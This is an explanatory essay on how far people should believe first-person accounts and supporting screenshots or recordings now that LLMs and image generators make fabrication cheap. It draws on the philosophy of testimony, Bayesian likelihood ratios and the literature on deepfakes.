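# Weighing First-Person Testimony and Personal Records When Any Artifact Can Be Fabricated

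## What counts as first-person testimony, and why do people rely on it?

Testimony is a statement that a person offers for others to believe. Philosophers use the word for any ordinary telling, not only for statements in court, such as when a friend reports last night's score or a stranger gives directions to a hotel. Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony. *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* gives the examples of passport numbers, parentage and dates of birth, which nobody would know without the word of others.

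Much testimony concerns the speaker's own life, such as an illness, a bad landlord or an assault. Often nobody else was there, so listeners check the account against whatever the speaker can show them, such as a letter, a photograph or a screenshot. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce fluent writing, can now write both the account and the documents that seem to support it, and other AI systems can generate images and audio. Listeners can therefore mistakenly believe an invented account, or dismiss a true one because it might be invented.

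### The basic terms

A neighbour who says that the bridge is shut gives testimony. If she adds that she was on the bridge when a lorry hit the railing, she gives first-person testimony, which is testimony about what the speaker personally saw, did, suffered or felt. If she later ticks "I cross the bridge every day" on a council questionnaire, she gives a self-report, which is an answer people give about themselves when asked. The photograph of the bent railing on her phone is an artifact, meaning any object that someone offers in support of a claim. The claim that it shows this bridge, on that day, after the lorry hit it, comes from her rather than from the photograph, and a listener who accepts the photograph usually accepts that claim too.

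Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several rival definitions. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book revived the subject, set three conditions. First, the statement must be evidence for what it states, and the speaker must offer it as evidence. Second, the speaker must have the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly. Third, the statement must bear on an unresolved question and address people who need evidence about it. On this definition, a story about a hospital stay from someone who never entered the hospital does not count even as bad testimony.

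Critics find that too strict. Someone who insists that humans spontaneously combust all the time seems to be testifying, even though his audience knows he is unreliable on the matter and his word is evidence of nothing. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, therefore uses a broad notion of testimony as serious assertions aimed at communication. This notion is more useful for judging a doubtful post, because the strict definition presupposes that the writer has credentials, and the reader has to decide how much to believe before learning whether that is true.

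### Why a person's word is a reason to believe

Coady remarks that when people are asked how they know something, "Jones told me" can be as proper an answer as "I saw it" (quoted in Diller 2010, *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*). The main dispute in the field is over what makes it a proper answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, reductionists treat learning from testimony as a kind of inference and put a relatively heavy burden on the hearer, while anti-reductionists liken it to perception or memory and put a lighter burden on the hearer.

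In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, David Hume gave the classic reductionist answer that witnesses have to earn trust. He saw no built-in link between words and facts. People believe witnesses because they have found that reports match the facts, and because experience has taught them that memory is fairly reliable, that people tend to tell the truth, and that people are ashamed to be caught lying. Hume held that experience also gives people reason for suspicion when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they claim, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently.

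The strangeness of the event also matters. Hume wrote that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", since nothing in a hot climate had prepared him for it. The reports were true, so a sound policy of doubt will sometimes reject a true account. In the extreme case of a miracle, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness is lying or mistaken than that the event happened. Modern writers make a related comparison with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

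Coady thought nobody could carry out Hume's programme in full. To confirm that people in general speak the truth, I may need Bill's word that Alice was right, then Carly's word that Bill is reliable, and so on in a circle or without end. Nobody has time to personally check a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology, so people would know very little if they could trust testimony only after such a check.

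Thomas Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, argued that trust in testimony comes before experience. He held that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and he called the second inclination the principle of credulity. His best argument for it is that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with age, and the oldest and shrewdest people would be the most trusting. Instead, small children trust without limit and learn from experience when to stop. Reid did not advocate believing everything, and he thought testimony was far stronger than its natural authority alone would make it when it came from many disinterested witnesses who could not have colluded.

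Coady took Reid's side and added an argument from language. According to the review in Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, he argued that people could not share a language unless their testimony were reliable. If people's reports bore no relation to the facts, a newcomer could hardly learn what their words meant. Fricker's reply seems right as far as it goes. A language needs some minimum level of honesty to survive, but that level is quite low, and it doesn't limit how often any one speaker may lie. Even if Coady's argument succeeds, it supports testimony in general and does little to support one particular stranger's story.

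Fricker's own proposal falls between the two camps in spirit, though she counts it as reductionist. She gives up on proving that testimony in general is reliable and asks only whether a hearer can have grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular statement. The utterance must be sincere, and the speaker must be competent on the point, meaning that if the speaker sincerely asserted it on that occasion, it would be true. Because the test applies to one statement at a time, even a habitual liar can pass it on a matter such as the time of the next train.

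Fricker thinks the hearer should monitor the speaker for both sincerity and competence. This monitoring is a mostly unconscious readiness to notice anything off in the speaker's manner or circumstances. While nothing looks off, the hearer may take sincerity for granted. The hearer may take competence for granted only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own name, their workplace, their tastes, or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of what the speaker is in a position to know.

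It is unclear whether people can do this monitoring. Several philosophers argue from results in social psychology that humans are not very good at telling when a statement is false, though the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also lists empirical arguments to the contrary. A written post also lacks tone of voice and manner, the cues Fricker has in mind for judging sincerity.

In *on testimony*, an interview with Marshall, Jennifer Lackey argues that speaker and hearer must both contribute to the justification of a belief based on testimony. She uses an example to show that the hearer's good reasons are not enough. A has excellent reasons to trust B, who vouches for C as an authority on wild birds. C tells A that albatrosses have a larger wingspan than condors. This is true, but B was wrong about C, who is neither honest nor competent and believes the claim out of wishful thinking. Lackey says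 that A has done everything right but still lacks a justified belief, because C is not a reliable source.

Lackey uses an example to argue that a speaker's reliability is not enough to justify believing their testimony. Someone sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English, with an entry about tigers eating some of the inhabitants of the writer's planet. Even if the entry is true and the alien is a careful diarist, the finder has no idea whether aliens value honesty, whether the language is really English, or whether such "diaries" are what humans would call science fiction. Lackey concludes that the finder should withhold belief.

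### When there may be no speaker

All of these writers assume that somebody produced the words and meant something by them. That assumption can fail for an unsigned post on a health forum. Someone may have asked an LLM for a moving story about a clinic, and the patient in it may never have existed.

A follower of Hume would ask how often accounts of this kind, from this sort of place, have matched the facts. Experience with friends and named witnesses does not carry over to a generated story, because their reliability rests on memory, an inclination to truth and the fear of shame, which are human traits. The person who prompted the story may have all three, but risks little shame under an invented name. Readers also gain new experience slowly, because they seldom learn whether an anonymous account was true.

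Reid's default looks more generous, but it rests on the claim that human speakers tend to tell the truth. Without that tendency, Reid thought, children would lie as often as they told the truth until reason or conscience taught them better. A story that a machine writes to order has no such tendency behind it, since whoever orders it can ask for a false story as easily as a true one. Default trust also gives way once the hearer has a reason against it, such as learning that a forum carries many invented accounts. The hard question for Reid and Coady is whether the general knowledge that fabrication is easy counts as a reason against *every* unsigned account. If it does, little default trust remains online, but if it never does, critics can repeat their old objection that the view permits belief in any random blogger whom one has no particular cause to doubt.

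The problem arises earlier on Fricker's account. Sincerity and competence are facts about a person's mind and situation, so if no person wrote the text, the reader can monitor only the prose, which might look the same either way. Fricker also says that her defaults hold only in a community where nearly all utterances that seem sincere are sincere. In other communities language might thrive, but knowledge gained from what others say would be "much less easily come by". A reader who relies on her defaults in a forum therefore has to ask which sort of community it is.

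On Lackey's view, a reader cannot gain knowledge from an invented patient's story. Even if the story happens to match some real person's experience, it matches by luck, as C's remark about albatrosses did. If the patient is real and truthful, the reader still needs some positive reason to believe her. Unlike the finder of the alien diary, readers usually have one. In Marshall's interview, Lackey sorts such reasons into those about the setting, the kind of report, and the speaker. A forum reader usually has some of each: how the forum vets its members, how ordinary the complaint is, and what else the poster has written over the years.

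Withholding belief is also different from judging an account false. A reader who withholds belief and then concludes that the account is false wrongs a speaker who told the truth. Philosophers call this testimonial injustice when prejudice leads the reader to that conclusion.

### One account, several claims

An account usually contains several claims, so the question is rarely just whether to believe it. Suppose a patient writes on the forum that she had a stabbing pain in her side for three weeks. On Tuesday, she says, she saw a doctor at her local clinic, who did not examine her and told her it was stress. She says that she left humiliated, that the doctor brushed her off because she is overweight, and that the clinic treats all its heavier patients like that.

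| Claim | How well placed she is to know | What else could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| She was in pain and felt humiliated | Better placed than anyone | What she told others at the time |
| The doctor did not examine her and blamed stress | She was there, though exact words slip from memory | The clinic's notes, a companion, the doctor |
| Her weight was the reason | She can report remarks and manner, but the motive is the doctor's | The doctor's explanation, how the doctor treats similar patients |
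| The clinic treats all heavier patients this way | One visit tells her almost nothing | Complaint records, a survey of patients |

The differences follow from Fricker's point about competence. She calls testimony a "rag-bag category" because how likely people are to be right depends on the subject and their relation to it. People are reliable about their own recent history, apart from the fine details, and much less reliable about other people's motives. Lackey similarly argues that a hearer can be relaxed about a speaker's name or dinner but should be more critical about politics or the achievements of the speaker's children.

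Separating the claims guards against two errors. A sympathetic reader may accept the patient's claim about the whole clinic because her pain is vivid and she surely knows about it. An unsympathetic reader may notice that she cannot know how the clinic treats everybody and so dismiss her report that she was never examined, which she was in an excellent position to know. Artifacts need the same handling. A genuine screenshot of her appointment confirmation supports the claim that she had an appointment on Tuesday, but it is not evidence about the doctor's motive.

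The patient's authority over her feelings, in the top row of the table, means that she is competent to report them. It doesn't show that she is sincere, and feelings are the hardest thing for outsiders to check. It also assumes that she exists. If somebody made her up, nobody had the pain and the Tuesday visit never took place. But a fabricated complaint would leave the question of whether the clinic mistreats its heavier patients as open as it was before.

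### What has changed

Anyone could always write that a doctor had been dismissive, and forgers have produced false deeds and letters for as long as such papers have carried weight. A detailed account with matching records was harder to fake. To fake this patient's case well, a liar had to know how such a pain develops and how a consultation goes, imitate the clinic's letters, and keep the dates consistent throughout. That took skill and at least a few evenings. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) describes early face-swapped videos whose makers fed a program hundreds of hours of a celebrity's appearances. An LLM and an image generator can now produce most of a case like this patient's in minutes, then do the same for a hundred other patients with different symptoms.

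Readers used to treat detail and paperwork as rough signs of truth. They had decent grounds of the kind Hume described, since few liars went to the trouble of fabricating them. Those grounds weaken as fabrication gets easier. Concern for reputation, another restraint on lying, weakens too. Rini notes that people who spread falsehoods tend to become known as liars or idiots, which gives even those without good will a reason to be honest, and that the chance of being recorded strengthens this reason. But a patient invented for a single post has no reputation to lose. Real patients also suffer, because a careful account and a letter from the clinic no longer set them apart as they once did.

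## How far should a story or screenshot move belief when fakes are cheap?

Suppose the patient from the forum adds a screenshot of a message from her doctor in the clinic's app, dated Tuesday evening. In it, the doctor attributes the pain to stress and says an examination is unnecessary. How much more a reader should believe her depends on how often people with a true complaint of this kind can show such a message, compared with people with a false one.

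Bayes's rule combines these two rates with what the reader believed beforehand. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 in favour of a claim mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 20%. The rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

For the screenshot, the likelihood ratio is how often screenshots accompany true complaints divided by how often they accompany false ones. If they accompany both equally often, the ratio is 1 and the screenshot doesn't change the odds that the complaint is true, however authentic it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. According to the encyclopedia's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios have become a common measure of the relevance of trial evidence, following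 work by Lempert in 1977.

### The same screenshot before and after cheap forgery

Suppose a reader starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the patient is telling the truth, and that 80% of truthful claimants in the patient's position can produce a screenshot, while the rest have deleted the app or lost the phone. If forging a screenshot is hard, so that only 2% of liars have one, seeing one multiplies the odds by 40 (80 divided by 2) and raises them to 10 to 1.

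If forging becomes so easy that 40% of liars can show a screenshot, truthful claimants are only twice as likely as liars to show one. Truthful claimants still show screenshots at the same rate, and the image may look identical, but it now raises the odds that the complaint is true to only 1 to 2, so the complaint is still more likely false than true.

Next, a reporter gets the log of the visit directly from the clinic. It shows a four-minute appointment with no examination. Suppose such a log is 15 times as likely if the complaint is true as if it is false. The patient cannot change the log, so her ability to fake images doesn't weaken this evidence. The reader can therefore multiply the odds by 15, raising them from 1 to 2 to 7.5 to 1. That is close to where the screenshot alone would have put them before images were easy to fake.

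| | Forging is hard | Forging is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Liars who can show a screenshot | 2% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a screenshot | 40 | 2 |
| Odds after a screenshot | 10 to 1 (91%) | 1 to 2 (33%) |
| Odds after a screenshot and the clinic's log | 150 to 1 (99%) | 7.5 to 1 (88%) |
| Likelihood ratio of no screenshot | about 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Odds after no screenshot | about 1 to 20 (5%) | 1 to 12 (8%) |

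The share of liars who have a screenshot also limits the likelihood ratio. At 40 percent, the ratio cannot exceed 100 divided by 40, or 2.5, even if every truthful claimant has a screenshot.

The example is too harsh in treating everyone with a false complaint as a liar. Some people misremember a consultation and have no reason to forge anything. If half of the false complaints come from honestly mistaken patients, and only 2% of those patients have such a screenshot, then 21% of all false complaints come with one and the ratio is nearly 4. Easy forgery therefore weakens a screenshot as evidence less when the main worry is error than when it is fraud.

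### When there is no screenshot

The bottom rows of the table cover a patient who has no record to show. When forging was hard, 20% of truthful claimants and 98% of liars had no record, so lacking one cut the odds that a claimant was truthful by a factor of about five. When forging is easy, 60% of liars have no record, and the odds fall by a factor of three. Because more liars can produce a record, both having one and lacking one become weaker evidence. It would be inconsistent to dismiss screenshots because anyone can fake them and then treat a missing one as damning.

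A missing record also counts more heavily against a claim when a true claim would usually have left one. The essay *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* gives two examples. If buses are frequent, half an hour without one is good evidence that the line isn't running. But the lack of a confession in a police interview is only weak evidence of innocence, because guilty people often don't confess.

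Few doctors put a dismissal in writing. Suppose only 10% of truthful patients have a message like this one, while 40% of liars would forge one. The screenshot's likelihood ratio is then one quarter, and seeing it should *lower* the reader's confidence in the patient's story. In practice, liars would probably forge less often where nobody expects a record, so this example doesn't justify treating every documented complaint as suspect.

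### Phantom evidence

A reader who still treats the screenshot as worth 40 when it is worth 2 overestimates its force twentyfold. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) analyses this kind of error in science. Its main example is software that uses a recording of brain activity to reconstruct what a person was looking at. The software's image generator can produce a photorealistic picture even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing.

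An output can look convincing without reflecting its target, and an observer sees only how it looks. In an illustration from the paper, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, so realism has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and is almost worthless as evidence. A harder test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out the true image from 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, passing has a ratio of 90, which makes it strong evidence that the same picture is genuine.

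Generative AI raises the denominator of the ratio, the probability of a convincing output when the target is absent. Its makers train it to produce things that people find plausible, and a plausible story need not be true. Observers miss this increase because they compare a convincing result with all conceivable outputs, when the system can produce only a small fraction of them and most of those look convincing.

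Kamitani and Shirakawa give a numerical example. An observer imagines a million possible outputs, and so assumes a convincing one would appear by chance only once in a million times if the target were absent. The generator actually produces a convincing output 1 time in 50 when the target is absent. If 90% of genuine outputs also look convincing, the observer perceives a likelihood ratio of 900,000, but the real ratio is 45. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the difference between the two, on a logarithmic scale, phantom evidence.

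Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. If someone tries 20 times and shows only the best result, the chance of at least one convincing output rises from 2% to about 33%, and the ratio drops from 45 to 2.7. Repeated attempts could also explain the rise from 2% to 40% in the screenshot example. If each forgery independently has a 2% chance of passing, a liar needs about 25 tries for a 40% chance that at least one will pass, which would once have taken weeks.

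Polishing a story or screenshot doesn't add evidence either. The target affects some primary data, someone turns the data into an exhibit, and the observer judges the exhibit. The data-processing inequality, a theorem, shows that later steps in such a chain can preserve or lose information about the target but can't add any. A sharper copy of the patient's screenshot may make the doctor's words easier to read, and careful prose may keep the patient from leaving out the date, but neither can give a reader more information about the visit than the original message and the patient's memory contain. New information has to come from another source, such as the clinic's log.

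### Why ten artifacts may count as one

Readers often answer doubts about one screenshot by pointing to the other nine, and sometimes that is a good answer. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, notes that a single item with a likelihood ratio of about 10 is not strong evidence, but ten independent items of that strength multiply to a ratio of ten billion. The ratios can be multiplied only if the items are independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, having one item makes the next no more likely. Items that depend on each other should instead be treated as a single piece of evidence, with one ratio for the whole set.

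If the patient posts five screenshots, they may be no stronger evidence than one, because anyone who can forge one message in an app can forge five in the same sitting. If 80% of truthful claimants have all five and 40% of liars can make all five, the ratio for the set is still 2, and the odds are still 1 to 2. Multiplying five ratios of 2 would give 32 and raise the odds from 1 to 4 up to 8 to 1, but that wrongly treats the screenshots as independent evidence.

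Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate the effective number of partly related items as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred items count as about nine, and a thousand as about ten. The formula comes from a simple statistical model, so for letters and photographs it gives at best a rough estimate of how much we overcount by treating related items as independent.

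Independent witnesses avoid this problem, and their agreement can be stronger evidence when it includes an odd detail. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) describes an eyewitness whose account would clear a defendant but is so unusual that it sounds made up. If a second, independent eyewitness gives a similar account, both become more believable, because two liars are unlikely to invent the same strange story separately. This reasoning is less reliable when the accounts could come from an LLM, since two strangers who ask the same model for a complaint about a dismissive doctor may well get the same telling detail. Anyone can also copy a detail that is already public. Agreement between accounts is therefore the strongest evidence when it concerns details that neither the model nor the internet would have supplied.

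Length can mislead in a similar way. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) proves that when the number of checks and the number of false claims are both fixed, a checker is less likely to find any false claims in a longer document. For example, if a statement contains ten checkable claims and two are false, someone who checks three at random has a 47% chance of missing both false ones. If it contains a hundred claims and two are false, that chance rises to 94%, and the checker would need 32 checks to match the original odds.

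This matters most when an account is largely true but contains one decisive lie. If the patient and her clinic are wholly invented, most of the hundred claims are false, and three checks should be enough to find a false one.

### From laboratory results to personal claims

Kamitani and Shirakawa wrote about scientific results, and some parts of their argument apply to personal claims better than others. The core applies fully because it is Bayes's rule, which holds for any evidence. Readers of personal claims can also make a mistake similar to the one about possibilities. They may think nobody could make up the green chairs in the waiting room and the doctor's half-eaten sandwich, but what matters is how often an invented complaint would contain *some* details this vivid. An LLM can supply them for every complaint it writes.

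The claim that polish adds no evidence beyond the primary data assumes that the truth affects an exhibit only through those data. This claim holds better now than it would have ten years ago, because a careful file is now easy to imitate. When few liars took the trouble to put one together, the visible effort was some evidence of honesty, even though it added no facts about the visit.

The share of truthful claimants who can produce convincing evidence also varies more for personal claims than for laboratory results. In the laboratory, Kamitani and Shirakawa can usually assume that a genuine result will look convincing, though they note exceptions where studies have little statistical power. Truthful people may have deleted the messages, lost the phone or never thought to record the conversation. Weighing a screenshot therefore requires estimating both how often truthful people would have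 one and how often liars would forge one. If few truthful people would have one, the screenshot can be weak evidence even when few liars forge.

The remedy Kamitani and Shirakawa propose is the hardest part to apply to personal testimony. They want scientists to measure the denominator with negative controls, by running the whole analysis on input that lacks the target and counting how often the output still looks convincing. But nobody can rerun Tuesday's appointment with the doctor behaving properly. A forum could ask volunteers to forge clinic messages and count how many fool its moderators, but that would show only how often a forgery passes once made. The 40% in the example also depends on how many liars attempt a forgery, which varies with what they stand to gain and how difficult or risky forging is.

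Finally, a fake artifact can accompany a true claim. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports a survey in the United States and Britain in which 6% of one group of employees had used AI to recreate a receipt they had lost. Another 19% had made up a purchase. An employer who proves that a taxi receipt came from an image generator has good grounds to discipline the employee who submitted it, but the ride may still have taken place. Similarly, if a patient fakes a screenshot to replace a message she deleted, the screenshot no longer supports her complaint and her willingness to fake it counts against her honesty, but the doctor may still have done what she says.

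### How common are inventions among the posts people see?

The odds that a record is fake, before weighing the evidence, depend on how common fakes are, but published figures often measure something else. AI-generated receipts made up none of the fraudulent documents flagged in March 2025 by AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims. FOX Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* reported that the share was about 14% that September. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%. These figures measure how many fakes are made with AI. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's co-founder Kunal Verma calls the share of all receipts that are fake "an extremely small percentage". AI may mostly have replaced older ways of faking, in which case the chance that a given receipt is genuine has hardly changed.

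*r/ADHD* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum about attention deficit disorder, ran 100 posts from each year through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged none from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 and 21 from 2025, 7 of which were a mixture of human and AI writing. Even if the detector made no errors, this wouldn't mean that a fifth of the 2025 stories were made up, because someone who struggles to organise a page of thoughts has an obvious reason to ask an LLM for help writing a true story.

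Readers also mostly see posts that other people have shared, rather than a random sample, and sharing can favour invented posts. Suppose that 1 post in 1,000 is invented, but that an invented post is 200 times as likely to go viral as a true one. Then for every 999 true posts that go viral, 200 invented ones do too, so about 17% of viral posts are invented.

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) followed about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, all of them for stories that fact-checkers had investigated. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. The gap was wider at the extreme, with true stories rarely reaching more than 1,000 people while the top 1% of false ones routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. If the 70% advantage applied in full at each of ten successive steps of sharing, it would compound to a factor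 of about 200. That figure is an illustration; very few chains run that deep, and most measured advantages are far smaller. News that attracts fact-checkers is also a poor guide to personal stories.

Measurements of AI content give little support for anything close to 200. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied posts on X that users had flagged as misleading. They divided each category's share of the most viral 1% by its share of all the flagged posts. The result was 1.56 for AI-generated images and 1.25 for AI-generated videos, compared with about 167 in the illustration above. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, found that AI-generated misleading posts got about 16% more reposts than other misleading posts, after adjusting for differences such as topic and account. Both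 studies compare one kind of misleading post with another, so they can't show how invented accounts spread compared with true ones.

AI writing by itself doesn't seem to bring much advantage either. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) found that Reddit comments identified as machine-written got about as much engagement as human ones, and in a few cases more.

The table shows the share of inventions among viral posts for several combinations.

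| Inventions among all posts | 1.7 times likelier to go viral | 20 times likelier | 200 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7% | 17% | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 69% | 96% |

If made-up stories spread even slightly more easily than true ones, readers who judge a forum by its viral posts will underestimate its members' honesty, and readers who trust a viral post because the forum is generally honest will trust it too much.

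Claimants also choose what to show, even when everything they show is genuine. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the effect of this selection with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. The report is true in both cases, but what it implies about the coin depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

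The doctor may likewise have followed a real message with another offering an examination the next morning. Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. Because the patient chose what to post, readers have reason to ask for the rest of the conversation, but the message she posted is still some evidence.

### What if nobody knows these probabilities?

All these numbers are guesses, since nobody has counted how many liars can produce a convincing message from a clinic. But a reader can often give a range, and *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) shows how to turn ranges of likelihoods into bounds on the final probability.

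Suppose 50% to 95% of truthful claimants have a screenshot, while the share of liars with one is 0.5% to 5% when forging is hard and 20% to 70% when it is easy. A truthful claimant is then 10 to 190 times as likely as a liar to have a screenshot when forging is hard, but only 0.7 to 4.75 times as likely when it is easy. If the odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 4, seeing the screenshot brings the probability to between 71% and 98% when forging is hard, and between 15% and 54% when it is easy. These ranges are wide but don't overlap, so the screenshot is weaker evidence when forging is easy, even if every guess is well off.

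Other conclusions are equally robust. An independent record with a likelihood ratio of only 5, a third of the figure in the example, still moves the odds further than the screenshot does anywhere in the easy-forging range. Five screenshots that are either all genuine or all fake have the same ratio as one screenshot, whatever that ratio is. If the share of truthful people who have a screenshot stays fixed, lacking one counts less against a claimant as more liars become able to make one. Easier forgery also helps the doctor, who can more easily dismiss a genuine message as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

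We can be much less sure whether the patient's complaint is true. With a ratio of 2, a reader who began at even odds should now think it twice as likely to be true as false, while one who began at 1 to 20 should still put the odds at 1 to 10. Both have read the screenshot correctly, so to settle their disagreement they would need to compare the reasons for their starting odds, such as how often complaints on this forum have held up and whether other patients have described the same doctor.

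## Did recordings keep testimony honest, and what if they no longer can?

Nobody filmed the patient's appointment, so readers of her post have only her word and a screenshot. If she had recorded the doctor, many people would have thought the matter settled. Rini argues that the chance that a recording exists also gives people a reason to tell the truth. She fears that deepfakes, realistic video or audio that AI systems create or alter, will weaken that reason.

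### The epistemic backstop

Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony. Part of their role is acute correction, which means exposing a false statement after someone has made it. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known in advance of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides publicly vouched for him. In 1974 he handed over a tape from his office on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Supporters who had vouched for him felt betrayed, and he resigned within weeks.

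In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released a recording from her phone. Fukuda replied that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public was unconvinced, and he soon resigned.

Rini gives more weight to what she calls passive regulation. People who know that a phone or security camera may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it accurately, even if they aren't especially honest. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, then admitted that he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey. Rini adds that an FBI director would surely have remembered Nixon's recorder and spoken carefully.

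On her account, recordings can check testimony because they are a different kind of evidence. A photograph depends mainly on the camera, whereas a painting depends on the painter's skill and honesty, much as a story depends on the teller's. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of this debate, quotes the philosopher Richard Moran as saying that a photograph is as good evidence as it ever was even if the photographer turns out not to be offering it as a true record.

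Deepfakes threaten this independence. A viewer who doesn't know whether a clip came from a camera has to take somebody's word for it, so the clip becomes one more piece of testimony. Rini expects a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which someone dismisses a damaging recording as fake and nobody can prove it is real. After enough of them, speakers would have less reason to fear exposure.

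Her evidence for acute correction is good, but passive regulation is more of a conjecture, since she only suspects that lying has declined since recorders became common. Politicians are among the most recorded people alive and few people consider them especially honest, though they might lie more without the cameras. Recordings probably discourage mainly lies that a recording could disprove, such as "I never said that", and have little effect on spin or empty promises.

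Even if passive regulation works as Rini thinks, it need not collapse when people trust recordings less. Suppose a liar runs a 20% risk that a recording will contradict him. If audiences believe nine recordings in ten, his risk of exposure is 18%. If they believe only half, it falls to 10%, which is still some deterrent. More cameras could make up the difference. If the risk of a contradicting recording rose to 36%, his risk of exposure would return to 18%, even with audiences believing only half.

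### Less information, and barns that aren't barns

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry, which he measures by the likelihood ratio. He compares this to coral snakes, whose stripes tell predators that they are venomous. As harmless king snakes with similar stripes become more common, a coral snake's stripes carry less information, even though the coral snake hasn't changed.

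Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, illustrate the argument with a video of a politician committing a crime. They suppose that such a video had a 0.9 probability of being true before deepfakes and 0.5 afterwards. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so if nothing else has changed, the video's likelihood ratio is a ninth of what it was. Fallis worries that viewers will believe fakes and also that they will fail to believe an honest witness in a genuine video.

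Convincing clips are cheap to generate in 2026, which strengthens this argument, because it requires only that false claims come with such clips more often than before. But the loss is uneven, because information in Fallis's sense depends on what the receiver can tell apart. An editor who knows who filmed a clip and has the original file may get far more information from it than someone who sees it in a feed.

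Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, asks whether a person who believes a genuine video *knows* what it shows. The question draws on an old puzzle in which Henry drives through countryside full of barn façades, happens to point at the only real barn, and says that it is a barn. He is right and his eyesight is fine, but he would have said the same of any façade, so many philosophers deny that he knows. In Matthews's version, Derek, a radiologist, correctly judges one lung scan to be free of tumours, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to all the others in the batch. The parallel would be closer if Derek's scan showed a real tumour, because a hacker who only adds tumours never produces a fake clean scan.

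Theories of knowledge differ on how many fakes it takes to prevent knowledge. On Duncan Pritchard's theory, a true belief isn't knowledge if the person could easily have formed a false one on the same basis. Something could "easily" have happened if the world would have had to differ only slightly, even if it was improbable, like a lottery win. Matthews therefore argues that a single fake in the batch would be enough to deprive Derek of knowledge. Since anyone online might come across one good fake, Pritchard's theory would then rule out knowledge from online videos in general. John Greco's rival theory requires only that people would almost always be right in their surroundings, so Derek can know despite one fake but not when the batch is full of them.

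Greco's standard is more useful now that anyone can make a fake, because it distinguishes a feed full of fakes from an archive that contains one. If one of a hundred tumour scans is fake, a radiologist who examines one at random should be 99% confident that it is genuine, however philosophers define "know". Matthews also mentions several studies in which people without philosophical training were willing to say that Henry knows. Whether or not he does, being right about one clip doesn't show that trusting such clips is a sound habit, and Henry can get better evidence by walking round the back of the barn.

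### Old fakes and professional norms

Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that viewers have always relied on people as well as cameras. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, without trusting any one of them in particular. Trust in news photographs likewise depends on a profession whose members treat manipulation as misconduct and punish it. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice worse without changing the kind of evidence a video provides.

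The practice has been imperfect. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of its supposed atrocities. He had posed actors and replaced their heads in the photographs with those of Communards. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles of the Spanish-American War. "Everybody 'fakes'", a photography editor wrote that year. Press photography became more trustworthy after journalists turned "fake" into an insult and made accuracy part of their professional identity, although one New York paper was still printing composite pictures of current events in the 1920s and 1930s.

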